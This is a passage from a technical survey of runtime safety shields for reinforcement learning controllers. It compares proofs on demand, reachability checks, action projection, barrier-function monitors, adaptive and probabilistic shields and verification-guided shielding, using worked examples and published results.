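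Their figures for extension also need care, because a simulation can pause for a proof while a real car keeps moving. A proof that takes most of a second may outlast several control cycles. For slower hardware, the team suggests letting the fallback act at once and verifying the state afterwards, so that the shield can admit that state on a later lap. This suits a racing car, which passes the same corners repeatedly, but does little for a system that rarely returns to the same states.

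### Checks that look only a short way ahead

Other runtime methods repeat a short calculation at every step and discard the result instead of building up a region. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* describes one for a one-tenth-scale car. The software computes every position the car could reach over a short period if it follows the advanced controller's command. If that set touches an obstacle, a track boundary or the predicted positions of another car, the safety controller takes over. The check works for any advanced controller because it depends only on the effects of the command. It assumes the other car will keep its speed and direction, so the guarantee doesn't cover a car that swerves.

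The handover test also needs stronger proof than a collision-free period. On the track, checking only one step ahead would allow the fatal move from 5 to 8. The check therefore has to extend far enough ahead that the safety controller can still prevent the violation when it takes over. The required distance depends on the safety controller, so someone has to analyse the controller too.

*Model predictive shielding* instead tests whether the system can return to safety. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) attributes the method to Li and colleagues and describes it as starting with a high-performing policy and a safe one. In each state the system visits, the method checks whether the system will stay safe if the high-performing policy acts, and switches to the safe policy if not. The track simulation has the same structure, with the agent as the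 high-performing policy and the fallback as the safe one.

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection*, Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022) examine all the available actions at once. Their shield computes the set of states the system could reach over the planning period and keeps track of which actions lead to each state. Each overlap between this set and an obstacle gives a condition that the action must meet. Of the actions that meet every condition, the shield picks the one closest to the agent's own. This may change the steering only slightly, unlike a switch to the fallback.

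Kochdumper and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 recorded or constructed traffic scenarios. An unshielded learner collided in 10 of them and reached its goal in 1,907, while the shielded learner never collided and reached its goal in 1,925. The shield planned 0.8 seconds ahead and revised the plan after 0.4 seconds, which guarantees safety only for the planning period. To make the guarantee last, they propose either having a failsafe planner take over when the shield finds no safe action or requiring every plan to end with the system stopped in a safe state. A plan that ends in such a stop is a proof on demand, because the stop serves the same purpose as the proven winning cells on the track.

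### Reserving time for the calculation

The system keeps moving while these checks run, so by the time the shield finishes a proof that starts from the current state, the system has left that state. Kochdumper and colleagues describe an established remedy, in which the designer reserves a fixed time for the calculation. The shield first predicts every state the system could be in when that time is up, then starts the proof from that set. If the calculation overruns, the shield continues with the safe plan from the previous step or runs a failsafe manoeuvre.

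On the processor of their small racing car, finding the closest safe action took 0.14 seconds on average. The car moves 7 centimetres in that time at its top commanded speed of half a metre per second. A road car at 20 metres per second would move 2.8 metres. Reserving more time reduces overruns but enlarges the set of possible starting states, and a larger set is harder to prove safe.

Henzinger and colleagues work out how far ahead each check must extend. Their method monitors a *barrier function*, which assigns a number to every state. The number must be negative in all unsafe states and at least zero where the system starts, and once it is at least zero, it must never drop below zero as the system moves. If these conditions hold everywhere, the system is safe forever. Designers increasingly train neural networks as barrier functions, but a trained network may violate the conditions somewhere,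 and checking it everywhere can take too long. For one network with 8 layers of 16 neurons, a specialised tool had not finished after two hours. The monitor checks the conditions only in the region the system could soon reach.

Suppose the monitor observes the system every ε seconds, every check finishes within ε, and the fail-safe needs a warning h seconds in advance. A check that starts at time t gives its verdict by t + ε. The next verdict may not arrive until t + 2ε, and if it is a warning, the fail-safe needs another h seconds. The first check must therefore cover the period up to t + 2ε + h. With an observation every 0.1 seconds and a fail-safe that needs 2 seconds, each check must cover the next 2.2 seconds. If checks take longer than ε, the monitor can start a new one in parallel at each observation, but each check must then cover a longer period.

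In a simulation of one satellite approaching another, checks that looked up to 20 seconds ahead took less than 16 milliseconds on average, well within the control interval of 0.1 seconds. But the proof requires every check to finish in time, and the checks take longest near the edge of the certified region, where a delay would do the most harm.

The monitor warned much more often when it looked further ahead. On a network that static verification had already shown to be faulty, it raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs when looking 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when looking 20 seconds ahead. Many of these warnings were about states the system would never have visited, so a designer who sets h much higher than the fail-safe needs will interrupt the agent without making it safer.

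A timely warning also helps only if the fail-safe works from the state where it starts. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the fail-safe may react too late near the edge of the certified region. Their theorem covers the timing of the verdict but not the fail-safe's behaviour, which the designer must verify separately.

### Using the time between decisions

Some agents don't have to decide at every step. A robot that has entered a corridor, for example, makes its next choice only at the far end. *Online shielding*, the method that Könighofer and colleagues propose, starts to analyse every option at the next decision point as soon as the robot leaves the last one. The results are ready when the robot arrives, so it doesn't have to wait for them.

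Other robots also move in the meantime, so the shield has to prepare for every combination of positions they might occupy when the decision comes. For each combination, it builds a small model of the near future and calculates the lowest probability of a violation that the robot can achieve after each option. The team implemented this for a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which the snakes must not collide.

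Online shielding gives a weaker guarantee than the safety game. It assumes known probabilities for how the other robots behave and looks only a limited number of steps ahead. It also compares each option with the safest one available and blocks any whose risk is too far above it. The robot therefore always has a move, but if the safest option carries a 30 percent risk of collision, the shield allows it.

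The timing idea doesn't depend on probabilities. When an agent on the track moves from 0 to 3, the shield can already start the proof about position 6, which the agent may propose next. If the agent goes back instead, the shield can still store the result.

| Method | What the shield computes | When | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof on demand (Maderbacher and colleagues) | whether the fallback is safe forever from the proposed next states | when an action would leave the known region | the fallback acts |
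| Real-time reachability | whether the agent's command leads to a collision within a short period | at every step | the safety controller acts |
| Model predictive shielding | whether safety will be maintained if the main policy acts | in every visited state | the safe policy acts |
| Action projection (Kochdumper and colleagues) | the safe action closest to the agent's, over the planning period | at every replanning | the previous plan continues or a failsafe acts |
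| Certificate checking (Henzinger and colleagues) | whether the barrier function is valid in the region ahead | at every observation | the fail-safe acts |
| Online shielding (Könighofer and colleagues) | the risk of every option at the next decision | between decisions | the shield blocks the riskier options |

Of these, only proof on demand produces a verdict that the shield can reuse, so the shield's workload can fall as the system runs.

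### Rebuilding the shield during operation

A proof on demand settles the states around one proposal and leaves the cells unchanged. The alternative is to refine the abstraction while the system runs, solve the game again and replace the whole shield. This takes more computation, but it considers every action instead of one fallback, so it can find winning states that the fallback can't handle. It can also prove that states are losing. There is no deadline because the old shield stays in force until the new one is ready, so a separate computer could work on it for hours.

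In *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020) rebuilt shields this way for simulated traffic lights. Their model counts the cars waiting on each of a junction's four roads. Because a queue has no fixed maximum, the model treats all queues at or above a cut-off as the same. The cut-off started at 3 cars on every road. Every 500 seconds after an initial period, the software raised each cut-off to the longest queue it had recorded, updated its estimates of how traffic behaves, computed a new shield and deployed it immediately. In one run the cut-offs had reached 8, 7, 11 and 4 cars after 4,500 seconds, and they stayed there. This refinement adds detail only where the system has been, unlike the splitting rule for safety games, which works inwards from the losing cells.

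Rebuilding the shield was fast enough, taking 0.2 seconds with a cut-off of 10 cars on every road and 15 seconds with a cut-off of 30, which gives about 1.8 million states. An earlier method treated the traffic-light controller as an opponent and had not finished after 15 minutes with a cut-off of 10. Pranger and colleagues gained this speed by modelling the controller's behaviour with estimated probabilities. A shield for an absolute safety rule can't rely on such estimates, because it must enforce the rule for every action the agent might propose.

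When an accident or roadworks shifted the traffic, the adaptive shields reduced waiting times by orders of magnitude compared with the unshielded controller. But these shields minimise an average penalty for unequal queues and interventions. If a new shield takes over at a bad moment, some drivers wait longer and the average recovers. Pranger and colleagues therefore did not need to prove anything about the moment of replacement, as they would have for a shield that prevents crashes.

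Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, test each new shield before they deploy it. The system's transition probabilities are unknown, and they look for a set of states in which the agent can remain for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. Their method proposes a larger set from data the learner collects while exploring under the current shield. It then tests the proposal on fresh data, collected with new starting states and a fixed policy and used only for this test.

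The new set must be tested on separate data because the statistical guarantee applies only to a set chosen before seeing the test data. A search through many possible sets tends to pick one that looks safe partly by luck, and testing it on the same data could miss the mistake. The new set replaces the old one only if it passes the test on the separate data and contains all of the old set.

The guarantee is still probabilistic in two ways. Each test has a small chance of approving a bad set, and these chances add up, so 20 replacements with a 1 percent error rate each could carry a combined risk of up to 20 percent. The safety level also applies only to N steps. If N is 1 and the safety level is 0.99, the agent's chance of staying in the set for 100 steps may be as low as 37 percent. The calculation assumes that the transition probabilities depend linearly on features the designer knows. Hashimoto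 and colleagues describe the repeated online updating as a practical template unless the designer adds a separate certification argument.

### Replacing a shield without a gap

The old shield keeps the system in a set of states A. The new shield keeps it in a set B, but only if the system is already in B when the replacement happens. If A contains states outside B, the system may be in one of them at that moment, and the new shield's guarantee then doesn't apply, even though both shields are sound.

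On the track, for example, a grid with cells of width four proves positions 0 to 7 winning, while one with cells of width three proves only 0 to 5. Suppose the designer replaces a shield from the first grid with a table from the second while the agent is at 7. The new table lists no action for 7, although the agent could safely go back to 5.

The simplest protection is to require that B contain all of A, as Hashimoto and colleagues do. The replacement can then happen between any two steps. If the designer refines the abstraction only by splitting existing cells and the model stays the same, this condition always holds, because splitting never removes a winning verdict. If the designer moves the cell borders instead, the software has to check the condition.

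If B doesn't contain all of A, the old shield can stay in force until the system enters B. The software must check for this after a step is complete. If it replaced the shield after an action was approved but before it was executed, the action could take the system outside B with the new shield already in force. If the sensors are imprecise, every state that fits the reading must lie in B before the switch.

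The system might never enter B by itself. In that case, the designer can keep both shields and let the agent go anywhere in A or B, defending each set with its own strategy. This arrangement is the same as combining the proven winning cells with a fallback's recoverable region, and the same proof applies.

A also includes the states that the shield has admitted through proofs on demand. Suppose an agent has moved to position 7 because the shield proved that the fallback works there. A rebuilt shield that covers only positions 0 to 5 would have no verdict for position 7, even though it contains every proven winning cell of the old shield. The new shield should therefore keep the stored proofs and the fallback they refer to. A repaired fallback and its enlarged region must also be deployed together. In the example with x, the enlarged region admits 6, but the unrepaired fallback would keep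 increasing x from there and exceed the limit.

All this assumes that the old proofs are still valid. If the designer rebuilds the shield because the brakes have worn or the floor has become slippery, A and every stored proof rest on an outdated model. Waiting under the old shield is then no longer guaranteed to be safe, and combining the two sets isn't sound. The software should discard the stored proofs or redo them on the new model. Until the system is in B, the agent has no proven protection, so the designer needs a last resort, such as an emergency stop.

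## Letting the agent into undetermined states

The remaining option is to let the agent into undetermined cells and block only the actions that could lead to a proven losing one. This rule needs no fallback controller and no proofs at runtime. It also never blocks an action that the exact shield would allow, because a proven losing cell contains no winning states. On the track with cells 0–2, 3–5, 6–8 and 9–11, it allows all 13 safe pairs of position and action, as well as one unsafe pair, going forward from 5.

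That one pair breaks the guarantee because it takes the agent to state 8, where every move is a violation, so the shield has no safe action to allow.

The proof for the blocking rule doesn't apply to the admission rule. The generous pass kept cell 6–8 only because of positions 6 and 7, but the admission rule treats position 8 as if it were equally safe.

Some shields allow the least dangerous actions when they would otherwise block every action. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* does this when no action meets its risk limit. At position 8, both actions are certain to break the rule, so such a shield would allow both.

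### Why average danger is a poor guide

The agent's choices determine which position in cell 6–8 it enters, so although only one of the three positions is losing, the chance that entering the cell leads to a violation need not be one in three. Suppose reaching position 8 earns a large reward and a violation only ends the episode. An agent that starts at 0 can find the route 3, 6, 4, 2, 5, 8 and then take it every time, so every episode ends in a violation. A designer could not predict this from accident figures collected early in training, when the agent was still moving mostly at random.

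In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, an unshielded agent's probability of reaching a bad state depended heavily on how it chose its actions. In a power management task, the probability was 13 percent for an agent that acted at random and 48 percent for one that only maximized reward. In a slippery corridor with a pit, the random agent was at greater risk, with a probability of 73 percent compared with 12.5 percent for the reward-maximizing agent. A test with random actions can therefore make an undetermined region look either safer or more dangerous than it will be for the trained agent.

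A penalty for violations can teach the learner to avoid position 8, but only after it has been there and only if the penalty outweighs the reward.

### Training where violations are harmless

Letting the agent into undetermined states is easy to justify in a simulator, where a violation only forces a restart. Visiting these states can also show whether they are safe or unsafe. For example, if the simulator is deterministic and matches the model, trying both actions from position 8 proves that the position is losing.

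The trained agent still needs a sound shield before it controls a real machine, and that shield will block some of what the agent has learned to do. The 2023 results of Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues favour training with the shield from the start, so it makes sense to use unrestricted simulation only to gather data, and to train the final agent with the shield it will have in operation.

### Verdicts as probability bounds

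Letting the agent into undetermined states can also be acceptable outside a simulator if the safety rule allows some risk, for example by requiring the agent to stay safe with a probability of at least 0.95. The value of a state is then the highest probability of staying safe forever that the agent can achieve from there. A calculation on cells gives a lower and an upper bound on the values in each cell. A cell is proven winning if its lower bound is at least the required probability, proven losing if its upper bound is below it, and undetermined otherwise.

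Suppose going back from 8 now takes the agent to 6 with probability 0.9 and makes it slip to 9 with probability 0.1. Position 8 then has a value of 0.9, and positions 0 to 7 still have a value of 1. The bounds for cell 6–8 should be 0.9 and 1, but the calculation gives 0 and 1. If the agent reaches 6, the calculation records only that it is still in the same cell. The cautious pass uses the worst position in the cell, so it treats the agent as being at 8 again and applies the 10 percent risk again. The lower bound therefore falls from 1 to 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on towards 0.

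Splitting the cell into 6–7 and 8 solves the problem, because both bounds are then 1 for 6–7 and 0.9 for 8. Position 8 is winning if the required level is 0.8 and losing if it is 0.95.

As with the cautious loop for absolute safety, intermediate values in this calculation are not yet valid lower bounds. If one extra round lowers none of the values in a claimed set, the set is confirmed.

*Temporal Logic Control for Stochastic Linear Systems using Abstraction Refinement* groups states into cells and classifies each cell using a game in which a second player picks the exact state within the cell and chance decides the random disturbance. A cell is in the yes set if the agent can satisfy the rule with probability 1 whatever the second player picks. It is in the no set if the agent can't do so even with the second player's help. All other cells are undecided.

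For a plain safety rule in a finite model, these verdicts match those of an ordinary game, because any violation happens after finitely many steps and so has a probability above zero. They can differ for rules that include a goal. For example, an agent that tosses a coin until it lands heads will succeed with probability 1, but in an ordinary game the environment can choose tails forever, so the agent loses.

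The method refines the undecided cells in two ways. Positive refinement separates the states from which some control input is certain to lead into the yes set, then divides them so that the states in each piece share inputs that do this. Negative refinement separates the states from which every input carries some chance of entering the no set. As in an ordinary game, further splits never change a yes or no result already reached.

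However, refinement may never finish. In one example every state is winning, but the random disturbance is as wide as the target, so the controller has to aim exactly at the target's centre. That takes a different input from every starting point, which no finite set of cells can provide. Even when refinement makes progress, the abstract game and the computing time grow quickly. For an object moving along a line with a small random disturbance, three rounds of refinement enlarged the game from 13 states to 250, with reported times of 7, 19 and 56 minutes.

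### Trusting the lower or the upper bound

A verdict can also be missing because the designer doesn't know the transition probabilities. More data helps with this, but smaller cells don't. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Their software estimates a range for each probability from the agent's experience and recomputes the shield as the ranges narrow.

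In their example, an action leads to an unsafe state with a probability between 10 and 30 percent, and the limit is 20 percent. The probability of staying safe is therefore between 70 and 90 percent, and it must be at least 80 percent. A *robust* shield uses the lower bound and blocks the action, while an *optimistic* shield uses the upper bound and allows it.

The robust shield can keep blocking an action indefinitely, because it blocks the action for lack of data and the agent can't collect that data without trying the action. Brorholt and colleagues warn that in the extreme this can prevent any exploration. The optimistic shield lets the agent collect the data, but the agent commits safety violations in the process.

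Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, can be used to estimate how many tries each shield needs. Estimating a probability to within 10 percentage points with 99 percent confidence takes about 265 tries. If a single transition decides the risk and its true probability is 30 percent, the optimistic shield needs roughly that many tries before it can justify blocking the action, and about 80 of them would end in a violation. If the true probability is 10 percent, the robust shield needs about as many tries before it can allow the action, and they have to come from a simulator or earlier records. The optimistic shield is therefore reasonable for training in simulation, but on a real machine the violations it allows early on would be real accidents.

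### How risk accumulates

Judging each action separately can be unsafe even when the probabilities are exact. If an agent takes an independent 1 percent risk of a violation at each of 100 decisions, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

Current tools often limit the risk of each action separately. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* calculates the probability of a violation if the agent takes the action and then behaves as safely as possible, and allows the action if this probability is within the limit. On the slippery track with a limit of 20 percent, going forward from 5 to 8 is always allowed, because the risk is 10 percent. But the agent does not have to behave as safely as possible afterwards. It can go from 8 back through 6, 4 and 2 to 5, then forward to 8 again. After seven visits to 8, the probability of a violation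 is more than half, and if the agent continues forever, a violation is certain.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* proves a similar result for shields that compare each action's risk with that of the safest action. For any strictness the designer chooses, there is a model in which these shields break the overall limit. Brorholt and colleagues also acknowledge that their shield ignores the risk the agent has already taken, to keep the calculation manageable.

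One remedy is to divide the total allowed risk among the decisions in advance. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) gives each decision its own limit, with the limits adding up to no more than the total. If the risk of the agent's action exceeds the limit for that decision, a fallback policy chooses the action instead, having been trained to be as safe as possible. For a total of 5 percent over 100 decisions, each limit could be 0.05 percent. If the run has no end, the limits can shrink so that their sum stays within the total.

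Their theorem assumes that the shield calculates risk correctly and that the fallback policy's risk from the start is within the total allowed. A cautious designer would also subtract that starting risk before dividing the rest. Otherwise, the fallback could incur its risk early in the run and the agent could then add more. If the shield has to learn the transition probabilities, Goodall and Belardinelli offer only a statistical guarantee.

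A fixed schedule can be very restrictive. On the slippery track, a total risk of 20 percent divided equally over 100 decisions gives 0.2 percent each, so the agent can never visit 8, where the risk is 10 percent. The agent also can't carry unused risk over to later decisions, because each limit applies only to its own decision.

### Risks on branches that never happen

A shield could instead keep a running total of the risk taken, but that total would reflect only one run, and a limit on probability covers all possible runs.

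Suppose a coin toss sends the agent left or right, and on each side it can choose a safe action or one that is certain to break the rule. If the probability of breaking the rule may be at most 50 percent, the agent may take the unsafe action on one side but not on both. When an agent on the left proposes it, the shield has no information about what that agent would have done on the right. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with agents that would have been safe on the right. If it allows the action on both sides, an agent that chooses it on both is certain to break the rule. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* uses an example of this kind to prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can in general both guarantee the limit and leave every safe agent alone.

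The paper then examines two shields that guess how the agent would have acted on the branches it didn't take. The first assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible. It never interferes with a safe agent, but it allows the fatal action on both sides of the coin toss. The second assumes the most dangerous behaviour. It guarantees that the limit holds, but it blocks the fatal action on both sides.

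A more useful shield starts by allowing only the safest actions and allows more with experience. It records what the agent proposes, and after each episode it tries adding the blocked choices one at a time. It keeps a choice only if the worst total risk of any agent it would then allow stays within the limit. In the coin-toss example, it accepts the fatal action on whichever side the agent first proposes it and blocks it on the other side from then on. The shield must wait until the episode ends to update. If it updated immediately, the same starting shield would allow the fatal action on the left in a run to the left and on the right in a run to the right, so the agent would break the rule every time.

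The paper compares this method with a shield that tolerates no avoidable risk and one that limits the extra risk of each action. The results for the reward-seeking agent, with an overall limit of 20 percent, were:

| Task | No avoidable risk: actions allowed | Limit per action: actions allowed | Limit per action: chance of violation | Growing shield: actions allowed | Growing shield: chance of violation |
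|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 2.0% | 73.5% | 12.5% | 93.6% | 12.5% |
| Power management | 77.1% | 100% | 47.9% | 87.0% | 6.2% |
| Drone, small map | 20.7% | 100% | 24.0% | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| Drone, large map | 16.0% | 91.5% | 13.9% | 73.3% | 19.7% |

The shield that tolerated no avoidable risk had no violations. The per-action limit failed in two of the four tasks, and in power management it blocked nothing. It did better on the large drone map, where it allowed more actions and still met the limit, but nothing guaranteed this in advance.

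How much freedom the agent gains from a tolerated risk depends on the task. In power management, the growing shield allowed 79.0 percent of actions with a risk limit of 1 percent, only slightly more than the 77.1 percent possible with no risk. It processed at least 700 queries a second and used less than 500 megabytes of additional memory. Its guarantee holds only if the transition probabilities are known exactly.

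### A risk budget with uncertain probabilities

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) drops that requirement. The agent has a *violation budget*, the maximum probability of a future violation that it is still allowed. With each action, it assigns every possible next state a new budget, which must be at least that state's unavoidable risk. The shield accepts the action if the average of the new budgets, weighted by the probability of reaching each state, is no more than the current budget. If those probabilities are known only as ranges, the shield uses the values within them that give the highest average.

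On the slippery track with a total budget of 20 percent, the agent can visit position 8 twice. A slip is a violation, so position 9 needs a budget of 100 percent, which contributes 10 percentage points to the average because the chance of slipping is 10 percent. After a successful return to position 6, the remaining budget is (0.2 − 0.1) / 0.9, or 11.1 percent. After a second visit it is 1.2 percent, which is too little for a third. If the designer knows only that the chance of slipping is between 5 and 15 percent, the shield has to use 15 percent. One visit then leaves a budget of 5.9 percent, which is too little for a second.

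The budget also solves the coin-toss problem. The agent can assign 100 percent to the left and nothing to the right, or the reverse, as long as it commits before the toss. This lets Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield admits every safe policy. No shield in the earlier framework can do so, because it has access to the agent's choices as they are made but not to its plans for the other branch.

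The proof of safety holds for any transition probabilities within the estimated ranges. The team calculated these ranges from samples, with 95 percent confidence that all of them contain the true probabilities. Samples alone can't show that a transition is impossible, so the designer must either know which transitions exist or assume a minimum probability for each. If the minimum is 1 percent, it takes about 460 samples of an action to have a 99 percent chance of seeing a particular transition at least once.

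The proof that the shield reduces the agent's reward only slightly needs the stronger assumption that the sequence of cells and actions identifies the exact sequence of states. This is true if every state has its own cell, but usually false for coarse cells. With coarse cells, the shield is still safe, but it may also block safe policies.

The experiments used two versions each of a media streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per action in each state. Shields built on simple probability estimates often broke the safety limit when the number of samples was small or moderate, although their agents frequently earned high rewards. The robust shields met the limit wherever the team could build them, and their agents' rewards approached those possible with known probabilities as the number of samples increased. In a slippery version of Pacman, small samples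 left the ranges so wide that no robust shield could certify the start state.

The proof is stronger evidence of safety than these tests. Each evaluation covered only 15 episodes, and a policy that breaks the rule in 10 percent of episodes has a 21 percent chance of completing all 15 without a violation. The team averaged the results over three random seeds, which helps only a little.

A violation budget doesn't remove the need for refinement. On the slippery track before the split, cell 6–8 has a lower bound of 0, so the agent would need a budget of 100 percent to enter it. With any smaller budget, the robust shield keeps the agent out of the cell, just as the blocking rule does. Once the designer splits the cell, the agent needs no budget to enter positions 6 and 7 and a budget of 10 percent to enter position 8.

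## Choosing a rule and testing the finished shield

A shield can combine the blocking rule, the fallback controller and proofs on demand to handle undetermined states, starting with the quickest check. These rules are compatible because each admits an action only if safety is still assured in every state the action could lead to.

### The order of the checks

When the agent proposes an action, the shield works out the possible next states and goes through these steps:

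1. If all the next states lie in proven winning cells, it passes the action.
2. If they all lie in proven winning cells or the fallback's recoverable region, it passes the action.
3. If some next states are still uncovered and there is time before the deadline, it tries to prove that the fallback keeps the system safe from each of them. It passes the action if every proof succeeds in time.
4. In all other cases, it executes the safe action it already holds.

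Suppose the fallback on the track always goes back and its verified region is 0 to 6. Moving forward from 2 passes at the first step, from 3 at the second, and from 4 at the third. Moving forward from 5 fails all three steps, so the shield sends the agent back to 3.

If the safety rule is absolute, this order excludes letting the agent into undetermined states without any of these assurances. Doing so is appropriate in a simulator, or under a rule that tolerates some risk and a shield that keeps a violation budget.

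### When each layer is worthwhile

Without a verified fallback, the shield can't use the second step. It can still use the third, because a proof on demand only has to cover the controller's behaviour from the states in question. Any controller that tends to return to proven winning cells is worth trying, since the shield blocks the action if the proof fails.

A proof can run before the action only if the control cycle is long enough. According to Jäger and colleagues, calculating reachable states during operation restricts the agent least but may overload a small onboard computer, while using regions calculated in advance is quick but more restrictive. If proofs take too long even when the shield starts them early, and the machine rarely returns to the same states, the designer should drop the third step and use the computing time to split cells before deployment.

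The second and third steps let the agent work in states where the fallback often has to intervene, so they suit machines that tolerate frequent changes of controller. Setting a condition for returning control to the agent reduces switching, and Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) apply one to a drone in *SOTER*, a programming framework for robots. The two controllers could still alternate forever without completing the task. *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (2026) proves, under its conditions, that its supervisor switches only finitely many times and that the system reaches its goal in finite time. One way to guarantee this is to make each recovery achieve more progress toward the goal than the agent can lose before the next recovery.

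### Bounding the lost freedom

The designer can't count the truly safe actions directly because the true winning region W is unknown. But W lies between two known sets: Y, the states in proven winning cells, and Z, the states outside proven losing cells. For any set S, let P(S) be the pairs of a state in S and an action whose possible next states all lie in S. Enlarging S can only add pairs, so

P(Y) ⊆ P(W) ⊆ P(Z)

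On the four-cell track, P(Y) has 9 pairs and P(Z) has 14. The designer can conclude that the blocking rule allows at least 9/14, or 64 percent, of the truly safe pairs. The true number of safe pairs is 13, so the actual share is 69 percent. The same comparison works for each layer:

| Shield | Pairs allowed | Share of safe pairs, at least | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking rule | 9 | 64% | 69% |
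| With the fallback verified on 0–6 | 11 | 79% | 85% |
| With proofs on demand as well | 13 | 93% | 100% |

The bound also helps the designer decide when to stop adding layers. The shield already allows 13 pairs, so further work could add at most one more, which in this example is the fatal move from 5 to 8.

If a tool runs only the cautious pass, the designer can replace Z with the set of all safe states. This still gives a valid upper bound, but usually a looser one, because the set includes states like position 8, from which a violation is already unavoidable. Counting by whole cells also loosens the bound. If the action *back* counts as possible throughout 6–8 because it works from 6 and 7, the upper count on the track rises to 15. For continuous systems, the designer can compare volumes instead of counting pairs. For finite models, the tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement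 Learning* calculates the risk of every state-action pair once, before training, which provides the data for a count.

Weighting the pairs by how often the agent visits each state hides part of the loss if the visits are recorded under the shield. Under the blocking rule, the agent never reaches positions 6 and 7, so the pairs there get no weight. Counting only positions 0 to 5 gives 9 pairs out of at most 12, which makes the shield look more permissive than it is.

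### Measures taken on runs

Pair counts don't show whether the blocked actions matter for the task, so the designer should also measure the share of actions the shield replaces, the share of time spent under the fallback, the number of proofs per hour and the task reward.

These measures need to be read together. For example, if an agent on the track always proposes forward, it repeats the cycle 3, 1, 4, 2, 5 under the blocking rule and 3, 6, 4, 7, 5 under the layered shield. Both shields replace three of every five actions, but only the layered one lets the agent collect a reward at position 7.

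The shield should record a reason for every refusal. If an action could lead to a proven losing cell, a better proof would not make it acceptable. Refusals caused by undetermined states may be avoidable, but if they are rare, adding another layer will achieve little. The record should also separate failed proofs from those that ran out of time, since a faster computer helps only with the timeouts. The number of handovers to the fallback and the length of each are both useful measures, because one long handover can be worse than several short ones. The test should compare the shielded agent's reward with that of the unshielded agent in simulation and that of the fallback alone. If the shielded agent does hardly better than the fallback, the arrangement may not be worth its complexity.

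### Switching the shield off where the policy is proven

A shield can also add a lot of computing time while rarely changing an action. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a simple navigation task called Particle World. Depending on the agent, the shield replaced 5 to 11 percent of actions but made the computation take 31 to 40 times as long.

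Dropping the shield wasn't safe. The team trained more than 250 agents on the task and examined the best five, none of which had collided in 100 trials. But formal verification found that each of the five would choose an unsafe action on some inputs.

Their remedy is to verify the trained policy, the neural network that chooses the actions, and to run the shield only where verification fails. The method has five steps:

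1. A sampling tool called ε-ProVe divides the possible inputs into regions that look safe and regions that don't.
2. Marabou, a formal verifier for neural networks, checks the regions that look safe. Any region with a counterexample joins the unsafe ones.
3. A clustering algorithm merges the unsafe regions, of which there were about 60,000 per agent, so that the test for being in one is fast. Merging may include some safe inputs, which only means that the shield runs more often than necessary.
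4. A solver can turn the merged regions into a short logical formula. The team left this step out of the final measurements because it made the test slightly slower.
5. At runtime, the full shield runs only when the input is in an unsafe region.

The results for five agents on each of two tasks were:

| Task | Steps with the shield active | Computing time, full shield | Computing time, guided shield | Saving |
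|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 29–45% | 31–40 times | 13–22 times | 41–65% |
| Mapless Navigation | 1–62% | 4.4–4.8 times | 1.5–3.6 times | 21–71% |

Times are relative to the same agent without a shield. Preparation for Particle World took 1.5 to 2.5 hours per agent on a computing cluster, and almost all of that time was spent on formal verification.

This treatment of unproven regions saves computation but gives the agent no extra freedom, since the shield allows the same actions as before. The verification results also apply only to the policy that the team verified. If the agent keeps learning, the map of safe regions is out of date.

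In Particle World, the agent's next step must be shorter than the distance to the obstacle, which is sufficient because the agent can stop at once. For systems that can't stop at once, the verifier has to prove that the policy's action passes the handover test.

Two details weaken the guarantee. The printed procedure moves a region to the unsafe set only if Marabou finds a counterexample, but the team also limited each query to three hours, so a designer must make sure that regions whose queries time out are also treated as unsafe. The team also typically counted a wrong action as a violation only if the network preferred it by a given margin. The network could therefore still choose a wrong action by a smaller margin in a certified region, where the shield is off.

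Another option is to change the policy where verification fails. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) guarantees that no run of the repaired controller from the given starting states reaches an unsafe state within a chosen number of steps. After each repair, the method recalculates the reachable states from the earliest verified step that the change could affect, or an earlier one.

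### Sampling instead of proof

For Mapless Navigation, a robot task with more inputs, Corsi and colleagues skipped the formal verification to save time and relied on ε-ProVe alone, which gives a much weaker assurance.

*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) describes ε-ProVe, a tool that draws n random inputs from a region and runs the network on them. If all the outputs are acceptable, the region counts as safe, and if all are violations, it counts as unsafe. Otherwise the tool halves the region and tests each half, down to a minimum size. Regions still mixed at that size stay out of the safe set.

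If all n samples are acceptable, the confidence that at least a fraction R of the region is safe is 1 − Rⁿ. To reach confidence α for m regions at once, the tool needs

n ≥ log(1 − α^(1/m)) / log R

For 10,000 regions, a confidence of 99.9 percent and R = 0.995, about 3,250 samples per region are enough. Marzari and colleagues used 3,500. On a small network with two inputs, the tool took 0.4 seconds and classified 78.5 percent of the input space as safe. An exact calculation took almost four hours and gave 79.1 percent.

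With these settings, up to 0.5 percent of each "safe" region may still be violations. If violations fill a thousandth of a region, 3,500 samples miss them all about 3 percent of the time, and if they fill a ten-thousandth, about 70 percent of the time. These fractions are measured by volume, and a reward-seeking agent may encounter the violations far more often than their volume suggests. Where an absolute guarantee matters, sampling should be used only to select candidates for formal verification.

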